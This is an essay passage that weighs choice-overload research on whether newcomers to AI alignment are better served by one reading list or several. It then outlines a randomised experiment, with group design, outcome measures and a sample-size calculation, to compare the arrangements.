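The best reason to expect lists to confuse newcomers is that newcomers are unsure what they prefer. According to Zhang and Xu, people who know the options do best with a larger set because they can assess more of them before they tire. A researcher might enjoy AISafety.com's 24 entries, while a beginner would do better with the seven introductory ones. These numbers are close to the sizes of the large and small sets in many of the experiments.

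One study gives some reason not to assume that every beginner wants a short list. *Choice overload*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, cites research by Hadar and Sood (2014), who found that people may be better served by more choice in areas where they feel ignorant, such as wine, and by less in areas they know well. This study can't outweigh the two meta-analyses, which both found that a large selection is easier to handle when you know what you want.

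How options are arranged may matter more than how many there are. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing coffee in which a larger selection reduced satisfaction only when the coffees weren't sorted into categories. AISafety.com sorts its entries, but the categories help only beginners who understand their names.

This research gives little support to using a single list, because the small sets in the experiments usually had five or six options. People who do better with six jams than with 24 might not do better still with one. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment that did include a single option, offering people one, four or 16 mental health exercises. Those offered four or 16 appeared more likely to do an exercise than those offered one, and they were more satisfied with their decision. The researchers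 suggest that people are more willing to act when they feel they have chosen for themselves.

A curator could offer some choice without offering several complete lists. In the current version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, participants first get an overview of possible threats and then see four options for further study: power concentration (50 minutes), gradual disempowerment (85 minutes), catastrophic pandemics (45 minutes) and the collapse of critical infrastructure (85 minutes). The options have clear names and times, and the overview gives participants some basis for choosing. This seems easier than choosing between whole theories of alignment on the first day.

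Most of the experiments tested consumer choices such as chocolates, pens, coffee and mobile phones. Some covered charities, mutual funds or dating partners, and *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* mentions studies of reading, projects and essays. In one of these, by Iyengar and Lepper, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Choosing an essay topic is closer to education than choosing a product is, but it commits someone to much less work than an eight-week course does.

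Reading lists are also free and easy to abandon, so a bad choice should be less worrying. It can still do harm if a person spends a month on a list that is too hard and concludes that they are no good at the subject. Few of the experiments followed people long enough to detect this kind of harm.

Satisfaction is also the wrong measure for some of the harm. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that people usually cope with large selections by using simple rules, such as taking the first acceptable option or the default. A newcomer who clicks on the first search result may end up with Vanessa Kosoy's list of advanced mathematics and still feel content, which would count as a success in an experiment on choice overload.

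### An experiment on reading lists

A randomised experiment could compare one list with many far more directly. The organisers would recruit people who want to learn about alignment but haven't chosen any material, then assign each person to one of three groups. One group would get a single general introduction, another a menu of five lists labelled with the intended reader, the hours required and the compiler's viewpoint, and the third a full directory. The menu and the directory would both have to include the general introduction, so that every group had access to it.

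A fourth group, in which each person receives one of the menu's five lists at random, would help explain the results. If people who choose from the menu learn more than this group, choosing probably has some value. If they learn no more, the labels aren't helping people find a list that suits them, though they might still enjoy having the choice.

The organisers would record who starts, who finishes and how many hours each person reads. They would have to count everyone they assigned, including people who never open a list. If the directory made all but the most determined tenth of its readers give up, those who finished might do very well on a test, and comparing only finishers would then make the directory look best.

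For the same reason, everyone should take the test of understanding, and be paid for taking it but not for finishing the reading. The questions would need to cover topics that all the lists teach, or the test would favour whichever list the examiners had used to write it. For example, participants could explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe and give the best objection they know. The examiners shouldn't know which group an answer comes from. A second test three months later would measure how much people remembered. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* describes a recall exercise that could also serve as a simple measure.

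The experiment would need a lot of people, because few finish anything they study alone. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two groups. If 10% of people finish with one arrangement and 15% with another, each group needs about 680 people, or a little over 2,000 across the three main groups. A difference between 10% and 20% needs about 200 people per group. BlueDot or 80,000 Hours could probably recruit that many. With the 28 or so readers per text in Gates and Burns's study, even the larger difference would be nearly impossible to detect.

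The same set-up could test the other two questions. One group could get no list, only advice to search for themselves, which would show whether curation helps at all. Another group could get the general introduction with half of its readings removed.

The organisers should also decide in advance to report results separately for people with different backgrounds, because an average over everyone could hide differences between them. If the case for many lists is right, a philosophy student should gain more from the menu than a programmer whom the general introduction already suits.

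Even a well-run trial of this kind would not test one of the main arguments for a common list, that people who have read the same texts can discuss them. To test that, the organisers would have to assign whole student groups instead of individuals, so that everyone in some groups reads the same list while members of the other groups choose their own reading. This would be harder, because members of the same group tend to resemble one another, so a hundred people in ten groups provide much less information than a hundred people studying alone. It would also be more realistic, since many newcomers read these texts in groups.
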